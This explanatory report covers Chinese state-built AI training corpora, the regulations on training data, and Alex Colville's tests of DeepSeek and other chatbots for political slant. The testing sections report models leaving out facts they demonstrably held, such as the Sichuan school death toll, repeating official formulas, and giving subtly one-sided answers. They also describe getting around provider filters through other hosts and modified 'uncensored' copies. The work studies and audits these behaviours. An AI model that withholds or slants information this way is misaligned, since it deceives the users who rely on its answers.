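# Alex Colville on State Media Training Data and the "Mainstream Values" Corpora for Chinese Language Models

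## Who is Alex Colville, and what does it mean to give a model "mainstream values"?

Alex Colville is an analyst who writes about artificial intelligence in China, including the data used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Models learn patterns from this data, which includes text, images and video. People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, and other state institutions have built collections of officially approved text, or corpora, on which Chinese companies can train their models. Colville sees the choice of training data as one way for the Party to tilt what those models tell their users.

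An announcement in the state press establishes that a corpus exists, but not that any company has trained on it or that the training changed a model's answers much. Each of those claims needs its own evidence, which is hard to get because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not released their datasets, as Colville pointed out in February 2025.

### Reading slogans and testing models

Colville covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project for about two years and wrote its newsletter, *China Chatbot*. The project is a research group based in Taiwan that studies Chinese media and the language of the Party. In 2026 Colville moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. *The party's AI* (Robin, Attrill and colleagues, 2025), ASPI's study of Chinese AI and human rights, had already thanked Colville for sharing expertise in testing language models.

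Colville combines close reading of official Chinese with hands-on testing. An example of the close reading came in July 2026, after Xi Jinping, China's leader, endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal and others took this as support for open-source AI models, which anyone may download. The first issue of Colville's new ASPI newsletter, *AI Under Heaven—01*, traced the four-character slogan (开源开放) to a 2017 policy document and interpreted it as a broad term for sharing any technology that might help Chinese AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, had applied it to chip designs that March. On this reading, Xi had promised much less than the headlines suggested.

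For the testing half of *Guided Intelligence*, a study with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues put questions in several languages to models from ten companies. They started a new conversation for each question, kept the randomness settings constant, and asked three times when the first answer left room for doubt. This qualitative study can show that a model repeats official wording, but three answers to a question are too few to estimate how often it does.

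The reading helps with the testing because official wording is easy to miss. Someone who does not know that "since ancient times" is part of Beijing's stock formula on Taiwan may take it for a remark about history. Colville and colleagues complain that most outside tests of DeepSeek in early 2025 stuck to notorious subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and recorded whether the model refused.

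### One question, three places to shape the answer

Taiwan has its own elected government, and the People's Republic of China claims the island but has never ruled it. A Chinese company has three chances to influence how its chatbot responds to the question "Is Taiwan part of China?"

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next in a very large corpus. Developers choose what goes into that corpus. Suppose it contains 1,000 sentences that open with "Taiwan has been", and 700 of them continue "part of China since ancient times". A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give that continuation a probability of 700/1,000, or 0.7. If the developer adds 1,000 sentences from the state press with the same opening and continuation, the probability rises to 1,700/2,000, or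 0.85, and every other continuation becomes less likely. Real models generalise across many phrasings, so their probabilities can't be calculated from counts like these, but the added sentences would still make the official continuation more likely.

Colville argues, without quantifying the effect, that a dataset stressing the official line on Taiwan makes a model more likely to relay that line as the truth. The supporting analogy is a facial recognition system that was trained overwhelmingly on white men's faces and proved less accurate on everyone else's. This is good evidence that models perform poorly on what their training data barely covers, but it doesn't show how much state text it takes to change a model's political answers.

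Post-training comes next and uses far less data, which developers choose more carefully. Staff write or grade sample answers, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. If enough examples answer questions about Taiwan with the official wording or a polite refusal, the model can learn to respond that way even if its pretraining corpus held plenty about the island's elections. The facts are then still in the model but seldom appear in its answers.

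Output filtering uses separate software to check the user's question or the model's answer and block or replace it, without changing the model itself. Colville and colleagues saw what looks like such a filter on the website of Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When asked about Taiwan, among other subjects, Kimi sometimes began an answer based on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. They connect this with an algorithm that Moonshot registered with the authorities in March 2024, which screens for "illegal and harmful information".

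Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone may download and run them. A downloaded model runs without the company's filter, so its answers about Taiwan won't break off halfway. But it keeps whatever pretraining and post-training put into the weights. If that includes the official formula, users can encounter it even offline and outside China. The downloaded copy can also be less frank than the company's website. Kimi's downloaded version gave answers on Taiwan's democracy that were closer to the official line than the website's, probably because the website could search foreign sources.

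Tracing an answer back to its cause is difficult because the downloaded model gives the same sentence about "ancient times" whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The sentence alone therefore cannot show that a corpus is responsible. Users can retrain the weights, but in early 2025 Colville could not say whether retraining can remove such a bias completely.

### "Mainstream values" and "core socialist values"

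In *China Chatbot 10*, Colville glosses "mainstream values" (主流价值) as "the Party's values", though the phrase sounds as if it means what most people think. The gloss appears in a description of a People's Daily laboratory that the government commissioned to find better ways of communicating those values. Official usage supports this reading, since the state uses the phrase when deciding what people ought to see. Since 2022, rules have required recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or article on a platform, to "actively spread positive energy" and conform to "mainstream values", according to a China Media Project passage reprinted in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

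The regulation on generative AI uses a different phrase, "core socialist values". The Party put forward these twelve values in 2012, and they range from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The individual values hardly matter in AI regulation, where the phrase introduces a list of forbidden content, including inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

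The two phrases overlap, and Chinese officials would presumably deny any gap between them, but in practice they set different requirements for a model. A chatbot that declines to discuss Taiwan avoids separatism, but it spreads values only if it answers and gives the official account. Colville and colleagues make the same distinction between censorship, which withholds information, and what they call information guidance, the careful selection of what the user is told. A corpus of approved text is well suited to information guidance but of little use for censorship.

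### What the rules require of training data

China's main regulation for public chatbots is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research that isn't released to that public. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take effective measures to improve what Colville translates as the "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity" of their training data. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources and types of that data to inspectors who ask. Article 6 promotes public platforms for training data, which gives state institutions legal encouragement to build corpora, but no article requires companies to train on them.

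The Measures do not define the key term "objectivity". Colville says that in Chinese law it would mean "Whatever the CCP says is objective." The evidence is partly circumstantial. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model describes "debiasing" the training data by filtering out contentious content, such as "values influenced by regional cultures", and its only example concerns American culture. Colville concludes that the developers were almost certainly treating human rights as one of those regional values. That may be right, but the passage Colville quotes does not mention human rights, and removing American bias from data drawn from a largely Western internet is a reasonable aim in itself.

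The technical standards beneath the Measures offer better support. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes in its introduction that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), has separate sections for the two stages of training, so the regulators plainly think both should be controlled.

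The best-known number in this field, five percent, comes from the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260). The committee writes cybersecurity standards under the authority of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Colville describes the document as non-binding and summarises its rule as a limit of five percent "illegal" material in the sources of training data. His summary is correct, but it is easy to misread as allowing five percent of the finished corpus to be forbidden text.

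The limit applies to each source, such as a website or an existing dataset. A company samples the source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must exclude it if more than five percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must then filter the content from accepted sources to remove the offending items. Finally, an assessor checks at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. A machine check of at least a tenth of the data must find at least 98 percent clean. A website with 100,000 pages could therefore be accepted with 5,000 bad ones, which the company would have to try to filter out, and a final hand-checked sample of 4,000 items could contain up to 160 failures.

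"Illegal and unhealthy" also covers more than politics. It includes 29 kinds of risk, among them copyright infringement, age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Only eight come under core socialist values, and one of those is violence and pornography. Many pages that have nothing to do with the Party would therefore fail, as would a page arguing for Taiwan's independence, which would count as separatism.

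TC260's document became the basis of a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard keeps the five percent test, the filtering and the sampled pass rates. The 2024 document's section on training data barred companies from using information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, but the 2025 text has no matching clause. Companies may still use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The word translated as "foreign" covers anything outside the borders of mainland China, so a Taipei newspaper counts as foreign text even though the standard treats Taiwanese independence as separatism.

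Colville explains that the limit is not zero because diverse sources make a sharper model, and developers accept some unwelcome material to get that diversity. A zero limit would also be impractical, since no filter catches everything in a corpus of that size. The standard's rules on refusal suggest a third reason. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of test questions that call for refusal, but no more than 5 percent of a second set, which covers China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to tell dangerous questions from innocent ones, which is difficult if its training data never included the dangerous views. It also has to give acceptable answers, and a supply of approved text would help with that.

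A company also can't rely on its output filter alone. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, and the State Administration for Market Regulation defines those answers as the model's direct output, before any other processing. One suggested way to meet this requirement is "safety fine-tuning", a form of post-training. This puts political control into the model's weights, so foreign users who download them get it too.

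The CAC enforces these standards through filing, which requires a company to register a model with the agency before offering it to the public. Under Article 17 of the Measures, services capable of shaping public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. National Technical Committee 260 told companies to assess themselves against its 2024 document and submit the report when they file. Colville and colleagues, relying on a guide for applicants on the Chinese website Zhihu, write that a company also submits its rules for annotating and vetting datasets, its test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that cut an answer short. CAC staff then reportedly run their own extensive tests on the model.

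The keyword figure is less binding in the standards than in that account. In the 2024 text it was a recommendation, and recommendations did not affect a company's overall result. In 2025 it moved to an appendix marked "for reference". Companies use the keywords to filter training data as well as to interrupt chatbots. How strictly the CAC holds companies to these numbers is unknown. In a note to their English version of the 2025 standard, CSET's translators doubt that the state can enforce its stricter measures on companies competing this fiercely.

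The companies do not publish their security assessments or keyword lists. If there is a record of which companies trained on a People's Daily corpus, the CAC probably has it.

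## What have People's Daily and other state bodies built?

People's Daily supervises the State Key Laboratory of Communication Content Cognition (传播内容认知全国重点实验室), a research institute hosted by the newspaper's listed online company, People.cn (人民网). According to Colville's November 2024 profile, the laboratory's job is to work out for the government how AI can strengthen online propaganda and censorship, then help technology companies and state media do it. China had about 500 state key laboratories by 2022, working on problems that the government considers strategic bottlenecks, and the Ministry of Science and Technology placed this one among the top twenty.

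In 2023 the laboratory formed an alliance to set standards for AI chips, with members including Tsinghua University, Huawei, JD.com and Qihoo 360. It brought in Baidu, Huawei, Kuaishou and Sina Weibo for another project, on how new media change the spread of ideology. Some of these companies build language models, so People's Daily knows whom to approach with a dataset. But as Colville describes them, neither project was about supplying training data.

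Its products at the time included a "clean" dataset for developers of AI applications, proofreading software that flags sensitive wording, a system for monitoring public complaints, and AIGC-X, a detector of AI-generated text and video. Colville could access only two of the laboratory's tools, one of which was AIGC-X. People's Daily advertised a 90 percent success rate for it, but it labelled both a photograph of a path near Colville's British home and paragraphs from a China Media Project article as AI-generated. These errors are a reason for caution about the figures People's Daily gives for its own products, including the published size of its corpus, although a couple of errors can't disprove a 90 percent rate and the small print restricts the detector to Chinese text.

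### Easy Write and the speech about a cat

The other tool was Easy Write (写易), which drafts speeches and articles from a regularly updated collection of People's Daily articles and Xi Jinping's speeches. Users choose whether it draws on the articles or the speeches. Colville asked it to explain the "Two Creates" (两创), a Party slogan, and got a sharp answer that cited several articles. For other slogans, it found only part of the history. Colville thought it could be a useful research tool for anyone studying Party language.

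Then Colville requested a speech called "My Favorite Cat" in Xi's style. The result opened with cats, moved on to pandas and later cited literature about cats, much as Xi likes to cite books. Colville guesses that the software matched the character for cat (猫), which is also the second character of "panda" (熊猫), and retrieved Xi's remarks about pandas. A request for Xi's thoughts on beating the morning rush hour produced only an ordinary article with no citations.

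If that guess is right, Easy Write looks up passages when a request comes in, a technique called retrieval, rather than relying only on what a model learned in training. The citations and regular updates also suggest retrieval. The cat speech is therefore weak evidence about how training on Party text affects a model. It does show that a collection of People's Daily articles and Xi's speeches is narrow. Such a collection covers Party slogans thoroughly but contains little about everyday subjects like cats, so a company that wants a general chatbot must find most of its text elsewhere.

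### The mainstream values corpus

The "clean" dataset is probably an early version of the mainstream values corpus (主流价值语料库), which People's Daily has been developing since 2023. By June 2026, the corpus held more than 96 million selected texts and about 790,000 question-and-answer pairs, according to People's Daily figures in State Media Monitor's profile *People's Daily*. The profile does not break the corpus down by source or describe how staff chose or cleaned the texts.

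Developers measure training text in tokens, so the size of the corpus depends on the average length of its texts as well as their number. Its 96 million texts would total 48 billion tokens at an average of 500 tokens each, or 96 billion at an average of 1,000.

The questions and answers may matter more politically than the articles, because developers use them mainly in post-training, where a small amount of data has a large effect. They would also help a company pass the official tests, which limit how often a chatbot may refuse to answer.

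People.cn's copyright page, *版权服务*, has a section on corpora for large models alongside articles, pictures and video. The page lists neither sizes nor prices, and its footer forbids use without written permission, so developers apparently need a licence. State Media Monitor calculates that content technology and data services, which include checking AI-generated content for other companies, brought in about 41 percent of People.cn's 2.075 billion yuan in revenue in 2025. Because the same group publishes the Party line and sells help in complying with it, a company anxious about approval might buy the corpus for that reason alone.

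In 2026 People's Daily began to organise other institutions around this work. An alliance for mainstream values corpora held a working meeting in June. In its report, *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), People.cn called training text the "fuel" of large models and wrote that its safety, quality and quantity affect the underlying character of AI. By November the website's menu of AI services had a link to a "corpus community" (语料社区). That month People.cn published a speech on "invisible communication", *在智能时代，做好“看不见的传播”* (2026). The speaker began with people's habit of asking AI whenever they are in doubt and described a systematic change in how the public gets its knowledge.

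On 3 December 2026 People.cn launched a platform called People's Source (人民信源). The announcement, *“人民信源”发布！构建智能时代信源新生态* (2026), discusses how to make authoritative information readable to machines and credible to models, so as to supply AI with "clean" source material. A launch speech is titled "Put authoritative sources into every 'AI answer'" (*把权威信源，注入每一次“AI的回答”*, 2026). This sounds at least as much like retrieval as training. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may find and repeat People's Daily even if its developer never trained it on the corpus. Search results are therefore another place to shape an answer, besides pretraining, post-training and output filtering.

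### Other official collections

An older and better-known dataset came out in 2023, when an official committee released 50 billion tokens of approved text in 100 million items. The committee belongs to the Cybersecurity Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会), according to the association's account of a later release, which IT Home (IT之家) reported in *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026). The Decoder, in *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*, placed it inside the CAC, an understandable mistake because the association does this work under the CAC's guidance. The difference matters because a dataset issued in the regulator's own name would put more pressure on companies to use it.

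On 15 September 2026, the association released version 4.0 of its basic corpus of the Chinese internet. The 2023 dataset was probably the first in the series. Version 4.0 is 120 gigabytes, or about 40 billion characters if the files are plain Chinese text, which normally takes three bytes per character. The association produced it with the national internet emergency centre and several companies, including Baidu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The association promises strict and careful processing but gives no filtering rules.

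None of these collections could train a capable general model alone. The Decoder compares the 2023 dataset's 50 billion tokens with about 410 billion in the filtered web text used for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 trillion for Meta's Llama 2. In a training set the size of Llama 2's, the 2023 dataset would make up 2.5 percent, and the People's Daily corpus between 2.4 and 4.8 percent on the estimates above. Newer models train on much more text. But those percentages may understate the political influence of these collections, because only a small share of any web corpus discusses Taiwan's status or Xi's record, and approved articles could make up a large part of that share.

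Xinhua reports a far bigger collection. Its AI agent for political news, Xinhua Yudian (新华语典), is based on a corpus of more than a trillion characters, and Xinhua's *“新华语典”携手多方共建工业互联网语料底座* (2026) describes it as steered by mainstream values. Xinhua says the corpus builds on its own authoritative data, but its journalism can't account for a trillion characters. At 10,000 articles a day of 1,000 characters each, the agency would need about 274 years to write that much. Either the corpus includes a great deal of other text or the count includes many copies. In September 2026, Xinhua also started a joint project with state and private companies to collect text from industry.

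The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, made a dataset called WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"). In *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, an August 2026 article for The New York Times, Pierson and Wang describe it as the largest of a handful of Chinese datasets that developers can download free from GitHub and Hugging Face. It covers history, law, current events, medicine, literature and sport in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. The reporters write that its makers designed it to align with "mainstream Chinese values", but they don't explain what the laboratory removed or added to achieve this. The phrase could refer to removing separatist material and pornography, which would be ordinary compliance with the rules on training data, or to adding extra state media on Taiwan, which would be information guidance.

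Some state collections have little to do with politics. Pengcheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室), a research institute in Shenzhen, offers 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, about nine times as much as the association's version 4.0. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled Aocang, a science corpus named after an ancient state granary (China Daily, *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research*, 2026).

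| Collection | Maker | Reported size | Content | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream values corpus | People's Daily | 96 million texts, 790,000 question-and-answer pairs | Selected texts; sources not listed | Apparently by licence |
| Chinese internet corpus 4.0 | Cybersecurity Association of China | 120 gigabytes | "High-quality, trusted" Chinese data | Download or request after registration and verification |
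| Xinhua Yudian corpus | Xinhua | Over 1 trillion characters | Political news and other text | Customers use the agent built on it |
| WanJuan | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Largest of the free Chinese datasets | General, in several languages | Free download |
| Pengcheng corpus | Pengcheng Laboratory | 1.1 terabytes | Chinese text | Researchers can train on it on the laboratory's platform but can't take it away |
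| Aocang | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No total given | Scientific data | Shared platform |

### The case for building them

Chinese researchers have long complained of a shortage of good Chinese text. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that this shortage often limits the performance of Chinese models, and they assembled datasets for pretraining and post-training in response. In *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, Li Xingteng, Feng and Huang (2025) find China's corpora lacking in both quantity and quality and propose a national platform to run them.

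Qu Weiguang (2024), in *大规模精加工通用语料库建设的范例*, writes that more than 90 percent of the good text used to train models such as GPT-4 is English and less than 1 percent is Chinese. These figures can only be estimates because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, though English certainly dominates. Qu was reviewing a book about a corpus of People's Daily articles that scholars in Nanjing had divided into words for language-processing research, following the example of an earlier People's Daily corpus at Peking University. The newspaper is useful for this research because it has decades of carefully edited, consistent Chinese, and a developer could want it for the same reason without caring about its politics.

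Models trained on too little data make silly mistakes. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported in 2023 that ChatGPT had called the basketball player Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States. It had also confused two classic novels written two centuries apart. Pierson and Wang recount that the same researchers also objected to "biased commentary about China" and noted that ChatGPT did not evade political questions. The researchers apparently saw factual errors and political frankness as one problem, and a government corpus could be meant to correct both.

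Others state the political aim openly. Li Dong, of the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024) that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on the content of its training corpus. Li wants China to treat corpora as a national strategy, keep their content in the correct political direction, and build them for the world as well as for China, so that it can gain the initiative in international opinion. This is one scholar's proposal and does not prove what every builder intends, but it shows that Colville did not invent the connection between training data and political control.

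### The plan to share data abroad

In 2026 the National Data Administration published a plan to turn China into a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. The plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, and for China to share them worldwide. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China promised data to help dozens of developing countries build their own AI systems.

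Colville told Pierson and Wang that the drawback is that this "gives greater power for authoritarian states to dictate a chatbot's values". That is a fair worry about a general collection like WanJuan, particularly in languages with less text online. A developer who needs Thai or Vietnamese text has fewer alternatives than one who needs English, and may not have the staff to check a huge free dataset for slanted history. The worry applies much less to records from factories or self-driving cars, which are a large part of what the plan covers. Foreign developers also decide whether to use the data, and they can filter it or mix it with other sources.

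Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees a commercial motive as well as a political one, because free data, like cheap models, could tie developing countries to Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, thinks Beijing's first priority is at home, where ministries and companies hoard data that Chinese developers need. The plan calls for getting them to share it and for replacing cheap manual labelling with work by experts. The government still struggles to make its own institutions share data, so it may take some time to supply other countries.

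### Do developers use them?

Those domestic obstacles affect the science corpus too, even though it carries little political risk. Fifty institutions joined the alliance behind Aocang, which has already issued 42 technical standards. But the officials quoted in Guangming Daily's *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026) complain that resources are scattered and that arrangements for authorising their use are weak. Li Mengli, Party secretary of the academy's documentation centre, warns that cooperation means redistributing benefits. An institute that spent years gathering measurements has little reason to share them without payment.

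Even a finished corpus may be hard to use. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, Zheng and Yang (2026), two researchers at Fudan University, propose nine conditions for a public corpus to be ready for AI. Five are technical: developers must be able to find, access, use, train on and trust the corpus. The other four concern its public character: openness, fair benefit, shared creation and legitimacy. By this standard, the People's Daily corpus is easy to find but falls short on openness, since developers need permission to use it and outsiders can't inspect it.

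The strongest claim that developers use the corpus comes from its seller, People's Daily, which reports that major Chinese model developers had deployed it by June 2026. State Media Monitor repeats this without naming a developer or a model. "Deployed" could mean that a company pretrained a model on all 96 million texts, fine-tuned one on some of the questions and answers, used them as a test, or bought a licence and did little with it. In 2024, Colville found similarly slight evidence of demand for the laboratory's other tools. One sales pitch advertised 200 users in just over a year, although state media and government websites had apparently adopted the proofreading assistant.

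Some organisations are more likely to use these corpora. Baidu and iFlytek almost certainly know about the Cybersecurity Association's corpus, since they helped to produce it, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own language models, which it can train on WanJuan. Local governments also encourage companies to use such corpora. Colville and colleagues report that Shanghai's Mosu Space gives AI start-ups free data, office space and cheaper computing power, but they do not say whose data it is. Using an official corpus also saves a company some of the work of proving that its sources are lawful and clean.

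The leading developers, however, have other sources that may matter more to them. Lu told Pierson and Wang that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model is American, its answers can bring in a different view of Taiwan. A company that collects text from the Chinese web will also pick up years of People's Daily articles, from the newspaper's own site and the many others that reprint it. Its chatbot could then repeat the newspaper's wording on Taiwan even if the company had never used the official corpus.

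## What do Colville's tests of finished models show about their training data?

When a company won't publish its training data, outsiders can question the finished model and infer what the data contained. Colville explained the reasoning with an exercise in a February 2025 issue of *China Chatbot*. Readers had three seconds to picture an object that has never existed, and Colville bet that whatever they pictured was a combination of things they had already seen. In this view, a language model likewise can't come up with patterns or ideas from outside its training data.

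This becomes an argument about political control with two more premises. Repeating a claim in the training data makes a model more likely to state it as fact, and the Chinese state can use its rules on training data to influence which claims are repeated. If all three premises hold, models trained under those rules should lean towards the Party's account even when no filter checks their answers.

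The first premise supports the argument less than the exercise suggests, because the training data usually contains the material for an unofficial answer. DeepSeek's models will discuss Tiananmen Square when they run on a user's own computer, and Colville accepts that their data must cover the subject. The argument therefore depends on how much of the data supports each account.

A developer can change those proportions by deleting text as well as by adding it. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences about Taiwan, deleting 200 of the 300 that depart from the official formula would raise the formula's probability from 0.7 to 700/800, or 0.875, without adding any text from People's Daily.

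This is why the "debiasing" passage in DeepSeek's V2 paper matters. If the developers filtered out foreign criticism of China as contentious, the official account would have made up a larger share of the remaining data about China. But the passage is about V2, and the DeepSeek models Colville tested come from its successor, V3.

### Answers without the filter

A slanted answer is evidence about training only if an output filter didn't produce it, so a tester has to rule out the filter first. In February 2025 Colville, in *DeepSeeking Truth*, reported tests of DeepSeek's R1 in three settings: the company's app, which connects to Chinese servers; the servers of Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models; and a local computer running "uncensored" versions, which other developers had modified so that they would stop refusing questions. Official framing appeared in all three. The local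 copies were of a smaller version because R1 was too big to run locally, so some differences between settings may be differences between models.

In one test, Colville asked how many schoolchildren died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. China allows discussion of the disaster along approved lines, so it is a better test of information guidance than Tiananmen, which models are likely to refuse to discuss. In Chinese, R1 described the rescue effort, the government's "deep sorrow" and China's progress in disaster prevention, but gave no number.

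R1 also displays the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning mentioned official estimates of 5,000 victims, international groups' belief that the toll was much higher, and avoiding unsubstantiated information and "negative comments about the government". Such reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused an answer. But the model clearly had access to the figure, so a gap in the training data can't explain why the answer left it out. Post-training that favoured this kind of reply is a likelier cause. In English, R1 cited Western sources on the earthquake and addressed criticism of the government.

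The "uncensored" version gave similar results on Taiwanese identity, which several institutions in Taiwan regularly poll. Asked in Chinese, it searched only for official data, reported finding no accurate figures, and repeated the formula about "ancient times". In English, it put the share of people who identify as Taiwanese at 50 to 60 percent, then cast doubt on the surveys. Colville also asked how many people in the United Kingdom identify as Scottish and got a plain percentage. This was only one control question, but it suggests that the model doesn't cast doubt on every poll about identity. The results also show that stopping a model from refusing doesn't make its answers neutral.

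Colville could also get around DeepSeek's filter by using Nvidia, which announced on 30 January 2025 that it would offer R1 through its own software. In the China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), he found no evidence that Nvidia had retrained the model behind its trial version. The answers defended China's record in Xinjiang and called Taiwan's "reunification" an "unstoppable trend". Colville doesn't say how many questions he asked or in which language. Still, DeepSeek's own filter could hardly have shaped answers on Nvidia's service, so the official line was almost certainly in the model's weights.

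Nvidia warned in its product information of "societal biases" from text collected on the internet, and left developers to deal with them. Colville objects that this makes the bias sound accidental. The tests can't show whether the bias was accidental, because a model could learn the formula about Taiwan from ordinary Chinese websites without anyone planning it.

### A stricter model from the same base

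A model's weights reflect both its pretraining and its post-training. Separating the two requires models with the same pretraining but different post-training. DeepSeek provided such a pair when it released R1-0528, an update to R1, on 28 May 2025.

The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), also by Colville, compares the two versions' answers about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The original R1's answer was detailed and tilted slightly towards the official view. R1-0528's answer began by calling China's claims "well grounded in history and jurisprudence", then praised the country's approach as peaceful. Its answers to Colville on other subjects described Tibet as "an inalienable part of China" and the nation as realising the "Chinese dream" under Xi.

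Colville had better data for this comparison than for most of his tests. SpeechMap, a non-profit that measures what chatbots will discuss, put 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several models in Chinese, English and Finnish, and used another AI model to label each answer complete, evasive or a refusal. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 26 of the 50 questions, the original R1 to 15 and R1-0528 to one. The labelling model will have made some mistakes, but the drop from 15 to one is too large for those mistakes or ordinary variation between answers to explain.

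According to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, R1-0528 uses the same base model as R1, and DeepSeek changed only the post-training. Pretraining produces the base model, so the pretraining corpus can't account for the drop from 15 complete answers to one. It probably doesn't account for the earlier fall from 26 to 15 between V3 and R1 either, because the OSAI Index, which rates AI models for openness, lists V3's base model as R1's starting point. The China Media Project calls V3 a base model, but SpeechMap probably tested the chat version, which had also been post-trained, since a raw base model only continues text.

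A fourth model from this family, R1-Zero, supports the same conclusion. According to a Chinese translation of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek‑R1*, the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. For R1-Zero, the rule rewarded correct answers and the required format, and the developers deliberately avoided steering the content. Colville and colleagues write that R1-Zero has "almost no information guidance at all", while R1-0528 has some of the most.

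If V3's pretraining corpus were enough to produce the Party line, R1-Zero should repeat it often. Colville remarks in an appendix on methods that it doesn't. This is probably the best evidence in Colville's work on where the slant comes from, and it weighs against the pretraining explanation, but it's only a remark, without questions or counts. A proper comparison would put SpeechMap's 50 questions to R1-Zero.

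Pretraining still matters, because a model learns most of its language then. Post-training may only need to make R1-0528 use phrases it had already learned from the state press. Some official claims also appear in English, where R1-0528 was otherwise fairly open and slightly more forthcoming overall than R1. Both models described Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, as Chinese "since ancient times".

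The Chinese templates also appear in answers on subjects that have little to do with China. When Colville asked R1-0528 in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it answered in detail. In Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Questions about Boris Johnson's time in office and the war in Gaza produced a similar split. The stock reply looks more like a trained habit of avoiding foreign politics than the result of simply absorbing Chinese state media, which have published plenty about Johnson and Gaza that the model could have drawn on.

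DeepSeek has not revealed what it changed, and *DeepSeek-R1's Update Leads All Open Models and Brings It Up to Date* lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed. For the original R1, the OSAI Index found no documentation of the post-training data beyond a reported size of 1.5 million examples. The 790,000 question-and-answer pairs in the People's Daily corpus would be a large addition to a set that size, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them. Its staff could have written suitable examples or had another model generate them.

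Colville thinks the change was political, and that government use of DeepSeek's model "in all likelihood" led to tighter control. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting the model for their services. In March DeepSeek updated V3, and SpeechMap found the new version more evasive too. The timing fits Colville's explanation, but DeepSeek could have tightened its models on its own initiative to win official customers.

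### Hard and soft propaganda

SpeechMap's labels identify evasions and refusals, but a full answer can also be slanted. *Guided Intelligence* therefore distinguishes two kinds of propaganda. Hard propaganda is a short, firm statement of the official position, often without the headings and lists that chatbots often use. It typically includes a slogan, rejects other views as illegitimate and recommends an approved course of action. For example, when asked how to support Taiwan's democracy movement online, R1-0528 stated the One-China principle, ruled out "any attempts to split the country" and encouraged exchanges across the strait.

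Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary chatbot answer. It may list several achievements and put all the criticism in one point, or treat criticism as opinion and the official view as fact. Asked "Is Xi Jinping a good president?", DeepSeek attributed criticism to people's "own values and beliefs". Soft propaganda is harder to measure because a reader has to decide how much criticism a fair answer would contain. Asking the same thing about another country, as with the Scottish question, is one way to make that judgement less subjective.

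For most of these tests, Colville and colleagues ran the models on their own computers or through another host instead of using the developers' websites. They warn that some hosts swap in different versions of a model, and that compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer can change its answers. Their main case was Alibaba's Qwen, which was the base for 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025.

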